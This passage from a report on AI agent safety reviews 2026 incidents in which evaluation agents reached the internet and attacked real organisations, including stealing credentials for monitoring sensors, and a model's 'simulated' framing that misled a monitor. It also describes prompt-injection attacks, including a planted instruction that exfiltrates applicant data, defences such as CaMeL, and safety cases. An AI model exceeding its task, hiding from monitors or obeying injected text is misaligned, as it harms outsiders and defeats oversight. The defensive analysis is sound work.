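Anthropic concludes that auto mode would have stopped two of the three attacks. It suspects that the research model's run looked too much like an ordinary hacking exercise, which auto mode was instructed to allow.

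When auto mode denies an action, the agent sees the reason and can try something else. In a small number of re-runs, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack after a denial, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was denied again. After three denials in a row, auto mode prompts the user to decide what to do. If each action had an independent 66% chance of denial, this would happen after about seven actions on average. At 7%, it would take about 3,100. Real denials probably come in clusters, which would lower the second figure, but a monitor that rarely denies actions will also rarely prompt the user.

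The live monitors that Anthropic built after the incidents are stricter. They block the action, end the task and alert a person. Anthropic reports that they reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents, but doesn't give a catch rate or a false-alarm rate. Anthropic designed the monitors with these incidents in mind, so the result is much weaker evidence that they would catch a new kind of problem.

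The cyber classifiers from released products would also have stopped all three attacks. They flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, even when given only the models' actions, and a single flag can end a session. Anthropic uses neither these classifiers nor auto mode in hacking tests because of this sensitivity, since most of the permitted work in those tests looks like an attack.

#### When the reasoning misleads the monitor

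The offline monitor missed Mythos 5's activity because the model's reasoning described its surroundings as simulated, and the monitor accepted this and treated the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and kept the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions instead of 1%.

Hiding the reasoning from every monitor would be a poor remedy, though, because only the reasoning exposed the research model. The monitor flagged none of the instructions, tool calls or results in that transcript. A company could run one monitor with the reasoning and one without, and respond if either raises an alert. On these results, that pair would have caught all three incidents, but three cases are few and the extra false alarms might be a burden. Anthropic is working on making its offline monitor more robust, and has meanwhile added another specifically to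 detect incidents like these.

OpenAI reports better results from its own retrospective tests. It estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. It also tested auto-review, a Codex feature in which another model checks actions that need extra permissions. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. But OpenAI had used hindsight to improve its monitoring of this type of behaviour, so the monitors may do worse against new behaviour. Alerts also help only if someone acts on them, and in June staff received one about the same test but let the agents continue.

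### Why layers must fail independently

Suppose a harmful action has to get past three layers of protection, each of which fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.01³, or one in a million. Reliability engineers often allow for shared causes by assuming that a fraction β of each layer's failures comes from something that defeats every layer at once. Then

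P(all three fail) ≈ 0.01β + (0.01(1 − β))³

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Chance that all three layers fail |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 |

If one in ten of a layer's failures has a cause shared by all the layers (β = 10%), complete failure becomes about a thousand times more likely. Over 20,000 runs with one harmful attempt each, independent layers would have about a 2% chance of at least one complete failure. With β at 10%, we would expect about 20 complete failures. A fourth layer with the same weakness would hardly help, because the term 0.01β would stay the same.

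The incidents of summer 2026 involved several common causes, meaning single faults that weaken more than one safeguard. At OpenAI, many agents shared a package server and login, which undermined their separation from one another and from the internet. Agents later stole credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, so the failure of isolation also put detection at risk.

At Anthropic, the common cause was that staff and models both wrongly believed the exercises had no internet access. Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on one layer of protection, the configuration of the environment. The claim that everything was simulated also undermined two others, Mythos 5's own restraint and, in the retrospective test, the offline monitor.

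Using similar models as agent and monitor may add to the problem. Anthropic stopped the Mythos 5 and research-model transcripts at key points and asked nine models whether the systems were real. Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 were the least likely to acknowledge that the systems were real, and the offline monitor also uses Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 answered as if it were the agent in that experiment, so it might judge better as a monitor, but the overlap is a reason to choose a monitor with different weaknesses from the agent's.

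OpenAI now recommends several independent controls for each security goal, covering prevention, detection and damage limitation. It also warns that agents can search for gaps quickly and thoroughly. An agent that finds a fixed flaw in a layer can use it every time, so the 1% in the calculation is optimistic for such a layer.

The invoice agent could have the same weakness. Its payment tool, its monitor and the manager's evening check might all compare account numbers with the supplier database. If a fraudster gets a false account number into that database, the payment will pass all three checks. Calling the supplier on the phone number in the original contract would be a far more independent check, and would take a few minutes for each change of account.

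### What changed after the incidents

All three organisations had stronger protections elsewhere but had not applied them to the tests that went wrong. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not this test. Anthropic had spent the spring improving its security. It had reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. By its own account, this work missed evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. AISI used finely tuned network controls in all its other evaluations, but in this one it gave agents open internet access to match what a human attacker would have. It had accepted that risk with weaker models and did not reconsider soon enough.

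| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | None for high-risk work, directly or through another service, except stored copies of web content for specific tasks | None by default in hacking tests, with exceptions agreed case by case | Staff must justify it each time, with tighter controls |
| Isolation | Virtual machines, with separate network controls around the sandbox and the wider cluster | Stronger sandboxes for high-risk internal hacking tests | Limits designed on the assumption that an agent may exceed its task |
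| Monitoring | Chain-of-thought monitoring of all training and tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | A live monitor that blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person | A live monitor that can flag or block actions |
| Checks beforehand | Regular automated attacks on its own systems | Partners verify the isolation, have the model try to escape under supervision and confirm that the task is solvable | Staff check that the intended solution works |

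The organizations emphasize different safeguards because their failures differed. Most of OpenAI's changes strengthen the kind of barrier that its agents broke through, while Anthropic's checks before each test should reveal a barrier left open by mistake. Weeks before its own incident, AISI described using advanced models to search its research platform for misconfigurations, but such a search would not flag internet access that was granted deliberately.

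Checking that a task is solvable addresses what made many of these agents go wrong. This is hard to do for the most difficult tests, because finding the limit of a model's ability requires some tasks that no model has solved yet.

Making these changes interrupted training and testing. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned run was still on hold, and the company reported significant costs and delays. Anthropic paused its riskier training for several weeks and had resumed most of it by August 31. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute had, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, made its three promised changes by October 1 and could resume most testing. It described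 these changes as a first phase.

There is no common standard yet for how much internet access a test should allow. Irregular, the company that built Anthropic's exercises, calls for an urgent discussion of such a standard in *Addressing Recent Incidents*.

### Is there evidence that the changes work?

There is some evidence that the new measures work, but nearly all of it is retrospective and comes from the organisations themselves. In tests on past cases, the newer monitors recognised the summer's incidents. Anthropic also searched transcripts of recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model had broken out of its sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find that models had made use of configuration mistakes, though none of these led to a compromise of outside systems. The search is reassuring about the sandboxes Anthropic already had, but it does not show how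 much the new measures added.

Outside experts have mostly helped with investigations. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped validate the main findings of OpenAI's investigation, and METR agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reported in its August account that outsiders had tried to break the rebuilt environments. A convincing test would have agents try to escape many times under supervision. The reported results would include how many attempts got past each layer, how many got past all of them, and how often the monitors raised false alarms. Counting how often layers fail together would show directly whether they are independent.

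Such tests may still be needed even if models become better behaved. On September 28, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Two weeks later, AISI argued in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress in AI had outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks.

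Protections can also weaken after a successful test. OpenAI warns that several unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can together open a gap that nobody intended, and it plans to have its own models attack its systems continuously. As a simpler check, the invoice agent's owner could have a script use the agent's credentials once a week to request a one-cent payment to an unapproved account that the company owns. The payment tool should refuse the request and the manager should receive an alert. If the tool accepts the request or no alert arrives, the agent should stop paying bills until someone finds out why.

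## What can be proved about an agent system

A proof covers every case that its assumptions allow, not just the cases that someone tested. Nobody can yet prove that a large language model will always act safely, but developers can prove that the software around the model will never carry out certain actions, whatever the model requests.

### Why the model itself is out of reach

A proof needs an exact statement of what it should establish. For a program that sorts a list, it is enough to state that the output contains the same items in the right order. Nobody has written such a statement for "acts safely". It would have to specify what the agent should do with every bill, complaint and odd request it might receive. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that the ways an agent can fail are open-ended,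 so designers cannot list them in advance.

Even if the property to be proved were stated completely, the proof would have to cover every input. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10^1000 possible 200-token emails. Mathematicians often prove things about infinitely many cases by reasoning from structure, but a model's structure consists of billions of numbers set by training. Nobody knows how to use those numbers to derive a general rule about what the model will write.

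A checker that sits between the model and its tools is much easier to prove things about than the model itself, because it may need only a few dozen lines of code, it reads requests in a fixed format, and its rule can fit in a sentence. Checking each proposed action against fixed rules before carrying it out is called runtime enforcement.

### A payment rule that can be proved

The invoice agent needs the finance manager's approval for any payment above €1,000. To prove that the harness enforces this, the company first has to express it as a rule about traces, which are sequences of events. Two kinds of event matter:

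- approve(b, a, x): the manager approves paying x euros to account a for bill b.
- pay(b, a, x): the harness sends that payment to the bank.

The rule is that every pay(b, a, x) event in a trace with x > 1,000 must come after an approve(b, a, x) event, with no other pay(b, a, x) between them. The last condition stops the agent from using one approval twice.

The checker keeps a set U of unused approvals, which starts empty.

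1. When the manager approves a payment, the checker adds (b, a, x) to U.
2. When the model requests a payment of €1,000 or less, the checker sends it to the bank.
3. When the model requests a larger payment, the checker looks for an exact match in U. If there is one, the checker removes it from U and sends the payment.
4. If there is no match, the checker refuses the payment and logs the request.

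| Trace | Event | Unused approvals beforehand | Checker's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Manager approves €1,800 to account A for bill 417 | None | Adds the approval |
| Allowed | Model requests €1,800 to account A for bill 417 | Bill 417, account A, €1,800 | Removes the approval and pays |
| Blocked | Manager approves €2,400 to account B for bill 418 | None | Adds the approval |
| Blocked | Model requests €2,400 to account C for bill 418 | Bill 418, account B, €2,400 | Refuses and logs |

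In the blocked trace, a fraudster has hijacked the model and substituted another account.

The proof uses a property of U: for amounts above €1,000, it contains only payments that the manager has approved and that the checker has not sent since. This is true at the start, when U is empty. U changes only when the manager approves a payment, which adds it to U, or the checker sends one, which removes it. Both changes keep the property true. The checker sends a large payment only if it is in U, so every trace obeys the rule. The proof assumes nothing about the model, so it still holds if the model is hijacked, makes mistakes or is replaced.

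It does rest on assumptions about everything else:

- Every payment goes through the checker. The proof is worthless if the agent can find a second bank token in an old file, as the PocketOS agent found its credential.
- Only the manager can create an approval.
- The checker finishes one request before starting the next. Otherwise two copies of the agent could both find the same approval before either request removed it.
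- U survives a restart intact, and the bank pays exactly what the request specifies.

An experiment with drones shows why the source of the approval matters. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, built a server through which language models fly aircraft. Before a dangerous command, the server asked for confirmation with a one-time code, but it sent the request to the model, and no person saw it. Models following an injected instruction returned the code and cut the motors of a simulated drone. A fixed check on the permitted flight zone, which the model could not override, worked much better. In 110 trials that called for leaving the zone, the models declined 48 times and the server blocked the other 62 attempts.

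A checker like this can prevent bad events by refusing actions, but it cannot ensure that good ones happen. A checker that refused every payment would still obey the rule. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by checking the agent's whole plan before it starts. The language model writes its plan as a short program, which software converts into a diagram of possible steps. A model checker, a program that explores every path through the diagram, then tests rules such as "every ticket the agent opens must eventually be resolved or passed on". If a path breaks a rule, the language model receives that path and can repair the plan.

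In a simulated security office, this method caught all seven unsafe plans the researchers wrote, while a simplified step-by-step checker caught one. The researchers chose rules that step-by-step checks cannot easily express, so the result shows that the method can check a different kind of rule, but gives little evidence of how often either method would help. Some facts, such as who can read a shared file, become known only during the run. Of 28 security policies written for an earlier system, the method could fully check 22 in advance.

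### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

The payment checker would still let a hijacked agent send a fraudster €900. Information-flow designs address the hijacking itself by tracking where each piece of data came from and limiting what untrusted data can influence. The best known is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025. It uses two models, an arrangement Simon Willison proposed in 2023.

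Suppose the manager asks the invoice agent to pay the bill for order 5521.

1. A privileged model reads the manager's request but never the supplier's email. It writes a short program: look up the supplier's account for order 5521, read the bill, extract the amount, and pay that amount to that account.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the amount.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its sources and the people allowed to read it.
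4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy, for example that the account number must not depend on anything in an email.

A hidden request for a second payment now has no effect, because the program contains only one. The fraudster cannot change the account either, but could still trick the quarantined model into returning a false amount. A stricter policy could also require a trusted amount, but then the agent could not pay any sum that came only from a bill.

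Microsoft's version, FIDES, makes the labelling rules explicit. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) defines anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data as untrusted. For secrecy, each label lists the permitted readers, and text that combines two documents may be read only by people permitted to read both. If Ann, Ben and Cem may read one document and Ben, Cem and Dana the other, only Ben and Cem may read a summary of both. The planning model can open untrusted text when it has to, but everything it does afterwards counts as influenced by that text, so the policies block most of its consequential actions.

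#### What the protection costs

Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and messaging software. Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o, and none against FIDES with its policies on. But the share of banking tasks completed fell from 98.8% to 52.5%. Many of those tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies are designed to prevent. In other cases the model mixed up which data was hidden where, and a stronger model, o1, did better.

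In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) later tested their agent, Randori, on the same banking tasks and re-ran CaMeL for comparison.

| Design and model | Successful attacks with policies on | Banking tasks completed without policies | Banking tasks completed with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, GPT-4o | None | 98.8% (ordinary agent) | 52.5% |
| CaMeL, GPT-5.2 | None in 231 completed runs | 66.7% | 37.5% |
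| Randori, GPT-5.2 | 2 of 432 runs | Policies always on | 75.0% |

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with stopping nearly all AgentDojo attacks at comparable task performance. In these reruns, though, turning on CaMeL's policies cut the number of completed tasks by almost half. Randori did better partly because its planning model can endorse data, meaning it decides in advance to treat a particular untrusted source as trusted. Both successful attacks exploited endorsement. The user had asked the agent to make a payment as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, Randori blocked the attack but completed fewer tasks.

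The comparison rests on only 16 tasks, each run three times, so the margins of error are about 19 percentage points for Randori and 27 for CaMeL. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool that would never appear in the plan for that task. Separating the two models was normally enough to defeat those attacks, so only the other 47 combinations really test the labels.

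In a newer Microsoft paper, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) dispute how researchers measure the drawbacks of information-flow designs. They point out that ordinary agents usually ask a person before each consequential action, while an information-flow design needs to ask only when it cannot show that an action complies with policy. They therefore counted the AgentDojo tasks that agents completed without any human approval. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent completed 24.3% this way, FIDES 50.1% and their new design, PRUDENTIA, 59.1%.

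PRUDENTIA's planning model has access to the policies and can take them into account when planning. It can also ask the user to endorse an email once, instead of asking for approval of ten separate actions based on it. On WASP, a benchmark of simple website tasks, PRUDENTIA blocked every attack and completed at least as many tasks as an ordinary agent. Injected text often distracted the ordinary agent from its tasks.

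Kolluri and colleagues assumed in their AgentDojo tests that a person would stop any malicious action they were asked to approve. In Anthropic's experiment, however, most testers failed to reject a dangerous command. Fewer prompts should reduce approval fatigue, but mistakenly endorsing an email is worse than mistakenly approving a single action, because the endorsement covers everything the agent then does with that email.

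### When one agent instructs another

A guarantee for each agent does not automatically cover a group of them. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents that each ran CaMeL: a coordinator, one with access to a database and one that sent messages. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

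The first two agents correctly handled the planted text as data. The coordinator's program then inserted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treats anything from the coordinator as a trusted instruction. The messaging agent's privileged model read the planted text and added a step to its program that emailed the details to the attacker. Each agent's own guarantee still held. Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that this gap exists in any such hierarchy of two or more agents with an untrusted source, provided the agents can be asked to pass on what they read.

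The proposed remedy sends instructions and data between agents separately, and an interpreter rejects any instruction that contains tool output. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and never with the new protocol. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without protection, so the benchmark's fixed attacks are a weak test of recent models. The argument from the protocol's design is therefore better evidence of its security than the lack of successful attacks in this test.

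On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, using CaMeL in each agent reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Adding the new protocol reduced it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. These designs therefore seem to lower the success rate less as models get better at writing programs that handle data they cannot see.

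### Adding up the chances of failure

No fixed rule can establish whether a model has understood a request, so for questions like this the best available result is a probability. Bensalem and colleagues propose three layers of checks, each placed where the information it needs first becomes available. Their example is a robot in a care home:

- The user layer checks the plan against the user's intentions and the home's policies, and rejects one that enters rooms during rest hours.
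- The operational layer checks whether the agent is approved to act in the current situation, and blocks a room where a clinical procedure is under way.
- The functional layer enforces limits during the action, and stops the robot when a resident steps into its path.

Each layer has an assume-guarantee contract. If the layer's assumption holds, its guarantee holds with a stated probability. The operational layer assumes the user layer's guarantee that the plan is authorised, and the functional layer assumes the operational layer's guarantee.

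If the layers fail with probabilities f₁, f₂ and f₃, then

P(at least one layer fails) ≤ f₁ + f₂ + f₃

This holds whether or not the failures are independent. Bensalem and colleagues use illustrative failure rates of 5%, 10% and 8%, which mean 50, 100 and 80 failures in 1,000 runs. If no two failures fell in the same run, 230 runs would contain a failure, and any overlap would reduce that number, so at least 77% of runs are safe. Assuming independence would raise that figure only to 78.7%.

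Independence matters far less in the care home than in the previous section, where every layer guarded against the same harmful action. Each layer in the care home guards against a different danger, so a single failure makes a run unsafe.

The sum is sound, but there is little evidence for the numbers that go into it. Bensalem and colleagues took theirs from published results for other systems. Measuring these numbers for a real agent is hard because each step depends on earlier ones, while standard statistical methods assume independent observations. Like any test result, the measurements may no longer apply once the model or its surroundings change. If several layers rely on the same model, they may fail together, in which case the bound is still valid but too pessimistic.

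An attacker can invalidate the numbers. The paper cites a test in which language models failed to recognise 12% of requests outside their remit and 71% of disguised ones. If the operational layer failed 71% of the time, the guaranteed share of safe runs would drop from 77% to 16%. Bensalem and colleagues assume a purpose-built check that would do better, but their 10% failure rate explicitly excludes attacks.

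They also argue that any adequate design must have these three layers. This argument is more convincing for a robot, whose movements software can correct midway, than for an invoice agent, which can do little once the bank has accepted a payment.

### What the rules leave out

A system can be proved to follow a rule and still do harm because the rule is incomplete. One of Nikolaou and colleagues' rules is described as "Human approval before strong action", but its formula requires only that the plan has already called the tool that requests approval, not that the human gave it. Unless that tool waits for the human to approve, a plan could pass the check and disconnect a computer after the human had refused.

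A series of permitted actions can also cause harm. Chu lists this among the features that distinguish attacks on agents from attacks on chatbots. The payment rule allows an agent to split a €1,800 bill into two payments of €900. The company could instead apply the limit to the total paid to each account over 30 days, and a similar proof would still work. But a fraudster with two accounts could get around that rule too, and an honest supplier with three €400 bills a month would now need approval.

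Information-flow designs have a similar gap. Untrusted text cannot add a step to the plan, but it can influence which planned steps the agent takes. For example, if the plan is to pay urgent bills today and all others on Friday, a fraudster can get a bill paid today by marking it "urgent".

Faults in the software around the model can break a guarantee even if the model makes no mistake. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter treated untrusted text as trusted once a program had inserted it into a longer text. Ramos Silva and Burke found several defects in their drone server's safety checks, including an altitude check that could have hidden a breach of the flight zone. They fixed the defects in August 2026, after some of the test flights.

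Finally, some distinctions depend on meaning. When a user tells the agent to pay whatever a file says, a forged request in that file can look just like a genuine one. The same kind of payment that defeated Randori had already got past CaMeL in its own evaluation, and CaMeL's developers considered it outside the threats they were trying to stop. Kolluri and colleagues concede that information-flow control cannot prevent a model from inventing facts or misreading its task. If the invoice agent reads €64.00 as €640, the payment will be wrong even if every label is correct. Koch recommends that ambiguous or high-impact decisions go to a person by default, which brings back the problem of getting that person to review them carefully.

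### Does AI's skill at proof help?

AI systems can now write long proofs in languages such as Lean, in which a computer checks every step. This should make it easier to prove properties of real code, and so to eliminate bugs in programs that implement correct algorithms.

Garby and colleagues wrote an agent harness in Lean and proved security theorems about the program that actually calls the model. They believe it is the first agent harness with machine-checked security theorems. The main theorem is, roughly, that changing the untrusted inputs cannot change the probabilities of the trusted results, except by affecting whether the program finishes. It covers every program in their language, including programs the model writes during a run, so it rules out faults like the one they found in CaMeL's interpreter.

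The guarantee is weaker for a plan that endorses untrusted data, as the two successful attacks on Randori showed. It also depends on people labelling every data source correctly and placing a check on every sensitive tool. The proof treats tools as part of the program, but a real bank's software is outside the program.

Someone still has to decide what to prove, even if proofs become easier to produce. A computer could verify a million-line proof that the payment checker obeys its rule, and the agent could still split the €1,800 bill. AI can also help write the rules. In Nikolaou and colleagues' system, a model proposes requirements based on the user's request by filling in fixed templates, and ordinary code rejects any that mention unknown tools before translating the rest into logic. This catches malformed rules, but a well-formed rule can still misstate what the user wanted.

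If AI writes the code and the proof, and a computer checks them, people can concentrate on the rule. The invoice agent's rule is a few lines long. The finance manager could read it in plain language and spend an hour trying to think of a payment that the rule allows but the company would regret.

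## How a safety case for an agent would work

Tests on old bills, limits on credentials, monitors and the proved payment rule each cover part of what could go wrong with the invoice agent. A safety case combines them in one argument that the agent is acceptably safe for a stated use. It also states what each step of the argument depends on, so the company can see where evidence is missing and what to check again after a change.

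### The parts of the argument

- The top claim names the system, its use and the level of risk its owner will accept.
- Subclaims divide the top claim into statements that are easier to support.
- Evidence, such as a test result or a proof, supports a subclaim.
- Assumptions are conditions that the argument needs but does not establish.
- Defeaters are facts that would break a step.

Suppose one subclaim is that the payment tool refuses payments to unapproved accounts, and the evidence is a log of 500 refused test payments. If the tool paid an unapproved account last week, that fact is a defeater because it makes the subclaim false. It is also a defeater if the tests ran on an older version of the tool, because the log then no longer supports the subclaim, even though the subclaim might still be true.

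A case must also explain why the evidence supports the claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published AI example that goes straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. A low score on a hacking test could mean that the model cannot hack, or only that the testers gave it too little time.

### From nuclear power to AI

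Formal safety cases began in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965 and later spread to areas such as healthcare, high-rise buildings and the machine-learning software in cars. They suit regulators who set a goal and leave each operator to show how it will meet that goal. Much of the work on safety cases for advanced AI builds on two papers from 2024, one by Clymer and others and the other titled *Safety cases for frontier AI*. The second paper judged that developers could already write rudimentary cases, but that cases for future systems would probably need significant research breakthroughs.

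Researchers at AISI have since sketched two types of argument: that a model cannot do the dangerous thing (inability), and that safeguards would contain the model even if it tried (control). The invoice agent can send money, so its case has to rely mostly on control.

The fullest real examples come from Anthropic. In October 2025 it published a pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage work in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic called it a risk report because it was not claiming to have met a risk level set in advance. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long and bases its section on misaligned models on eight numbered claims. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as reasoning about a harmful plan without writing it down. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if this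 one were false.

These documents are about catastrophes, so a company can't use them to judge whether an agent will pay its bills correctly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August section explicitly excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model therefore needs its own safety case.

Feakins and colleagues' broader objection to the AI work is that developers mostly argue at the end that a finished model is safe to deploy, while engineers in other industries start a safety case when they start designing and keep it up to date until they retire the system. An aircraft is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, not just because it didn't crash in tests. The main reason for borrowing the method is its long use in other industries, so if AI developers leave out most of what those industries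 do, that history is no longer a reason to use it.

### A case for the invoice agent

The company's top claim might read: "For the next six months, this agent can pay bills of up to €1,000 without approval. It will pay at most one bill in 1,000 wrongly, and mistakes or fraud will cost at most €5,000 in a day." An attached page would list the exact versions of the model and harness, along with every tool and credential.

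| | Subclaim | Evidence | Possible defeater | Change that forces a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | With no attacker, at most one payment in 1,000 is wrong | No errors on 3,000 bills picked at random from last year's | A large supplier has changed its invoice format | New model, new instructions or a new type of bill |
| Security | Even a hijacked agent can pay only approved accounts, and at most €5,000 a day | A proof about the payment checker, and a search for other bank credentials | A fraudster gets an account onto the approved list | New tool, new credential or a new way to approve accounts |
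| Controllability | The manager can see and cancel any payment before five o'clock | Drills in which a colleague adds a strange payment to the day's list | The manager is on holiday | Permission to pay instantly, or many more payments a day |

The evidence varies in strength. By the rule of three, 3,000 bills processed without an error support an upper bound of 0.1% on the error rate, which just meets the claim. Even after ten successful drills, the manager might still miss about one strange payment in four. The company should therefore not rely on the manager to keep losses under €5,000 a day, and in this design the payment checker does that.

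If the company switches to another model, the proof stays valid, but the company would have to repeat the test on 3,000 bills because the earlier results describe the old model's behaviour. If the agent gains a tool for adding suppliers, the proof may still be correct but no longer support the security subclaim, because a hijacked agent could use the tool to approve the fraudster's account.

The step from the three subclaims to the top claim also needs checking. An employee who can edit the approved list could add a friend's account, and none of the subclaims rules that out. The company could add a subclaim about its own staff or exclude insider fraud from the top claim. Feakins and colleagues point out that engineers have traditionally kept safety and security cases separate. Combining them makes sense here because the same tool makes both mistaken and fraudulent payments. However, the security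 evidence needs more frequent review because attackers adapt.

### The untested assumption in the summer tests

The same method can be applied to the hacking exercises in which Claude models attacked real organisations. Anthropic has published no safety case for those exercises, but its accounts contain most of what one would have needed. The top claim would have been that running a model without its cyber classifiers would not harm outsiders. The main assumption was that the environment had no internet access, and four other parts of the set-up made sense only if that was true:

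- Anthropic switched off the classifiers. In July, Anthropic wrote of this practice, "That is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained."
- The instructions set no limits on where the agent could look for the flag.
- For most evaluations, Anthropic ran only automated reviews, on a sample of transcripts and after the runs had ended.
- The instructions told the model that its surroundings were simulated, so its own caution about real targets was less likely to help.

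If the assumption failed, all four failed with it. Let q be the probability that the environment is open to the internet. Then

P(harm) ≤ P(harm if sealed) + q

If the staff were 99% sure that the environment was sealed, the argument could not guarantee a risk of harm below 1%, however good the rest of it was. More runs would not reduce this uncertainty, because a misconfigured environment exposes every run.

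Someone could easily have checked by trying to open a public website from one of the practice machines. Anthropic started looking on July 23, found signs of internet access, and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. The earliest of the four incidents had happened in January.

A written case might still have missed the problem. The two companies had misunderstood each other, so the evidence column could have contained a sincere but false statement that the partner's environment was sealed. Anthropic also had written risk assessments at the time, including the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated April 7, the same month as the earliest incidents in the July disclosure. But Anthropic's security work that spring had missed outside evaluations like these.

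Another case from Anthropic shows that a false assumption can survive in a written assessment. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the company downgraded the verdict in its February report after disclosing that the filters had been off. They had been off for eleven months before Anthropic noticed, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the risk report. The February report at least contained a specific verdict that the company could correct.

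A safety case would therefore probably have exposed the open connection if its rules required a direct test of any assumption that several steps depended on, but probably not if they accepted a partner's assurance instead.

The other two tests that summer depended on different assumptions.

| Test | Assumption | What could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's exercises | The practice machines cannot reach the internet | Trying to open a public website |
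| OpenAI's ExploitGym run | Agents can use the package server only to download software | Staff's own discovery in May that agents had used it to get online |
| UK institute's challenges | Agents with internet access will leave outsiders alone | Reviewing the risk when more capable models arrived |

Trying to open a website from the sandbox would have been too weak a test for OpenAI, because its sandboxes did block direct access. But in May, a team noticed misuse of the package server, which was a defeater (evidence that undermines a safety case). If a safety case had named the package server as a critical assumption, that team would have had a reason to tell whoever was responsible for the tests.

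### What aviation requires

Airliner software has to meet a much stricter standard of evidence. In *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, Zietsman (2026) describes the main standard, DO-178C, and asks how much of it could apply to AI. For the most critical software, engineers must be able to trace every requirement to code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Code without a requirement counts as a fault even if it works. The evidence must also pass review by someone who did not produce it.

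| | Aviation software | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Precise written requirements | Instructions in ordinary language, which a model may interpret in several ways |
| Assurance levels | Five, with the strictest for software whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident | None in general use |
| Traceable evidence | Links each requirement to particular code and tests | Test results show how often a behaviour occurs, but nobody can point to the part of the model that implements a rule |
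| After a change | The applicant must show which earlier evidence still applies | A company can swap the model and keep the old test results |

The last row draws on a related standard for the tools that engineers use in certification. If only the tool's environment changes, the applicant must show that the new environment is equivalent. If the tool itself changes, the applicant uses an impact analysis to decide what to repeat. The invoice agent's table follows the same principle, since a new model invalidates the test on old bills but not the proof.

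Aviation regulators have found that DO-178C does not fit machine learning. Zietsman quotes a European study that calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic". He therefore proposes applying the standard's discipline to the documents that govern an agent, such as its system prompt. Each document should define success, set the agent's scope, state how people will check the results and list the changes that would make the document invalid.

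This would have only partly helped Anthropic. A check for a stated scope would have caught the missing limits on where agents could look for the flag. But the sentence about internet access was clear and complete, and only a test of the environment could have shown that it was false. Zietsman also reports that 37% of AI governance documents fall below a threshold for structural quality, but he promotes his own framework, PromptQ, for setting such requirements. A well-structured document also does not ensure that a model will follow it.

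Graded levels seem easier to borrow. Syed and colleagues suggest four risk tiers based on the consequences of failure. They put financial account management in the second-highest tier, which covers significant but recoverable harm, and scheduling one tier below. The invoice agent would therefore need stronger evidence than a calendar assistant on the same model. If the invoice agent could make large, irreversible transfers, it would arguably move up a tier.

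### AGENTSAFE and other proposed workflows

Several papers set out how a company could gather the evidence for a safety case. In *AGENTSAFE*, Khan, Joyce and Habiba (2025) of IBM start by listing everything an agent can do and recording the risks of each capability in a register. They use the register to set limits on the agent, decide which actions need human approval, and build a bank of test scenarios, which produce a "Risk Coverage Score" before release. After release, software compares the agent's actions with approved policies and looks for gradual changes in its goals.

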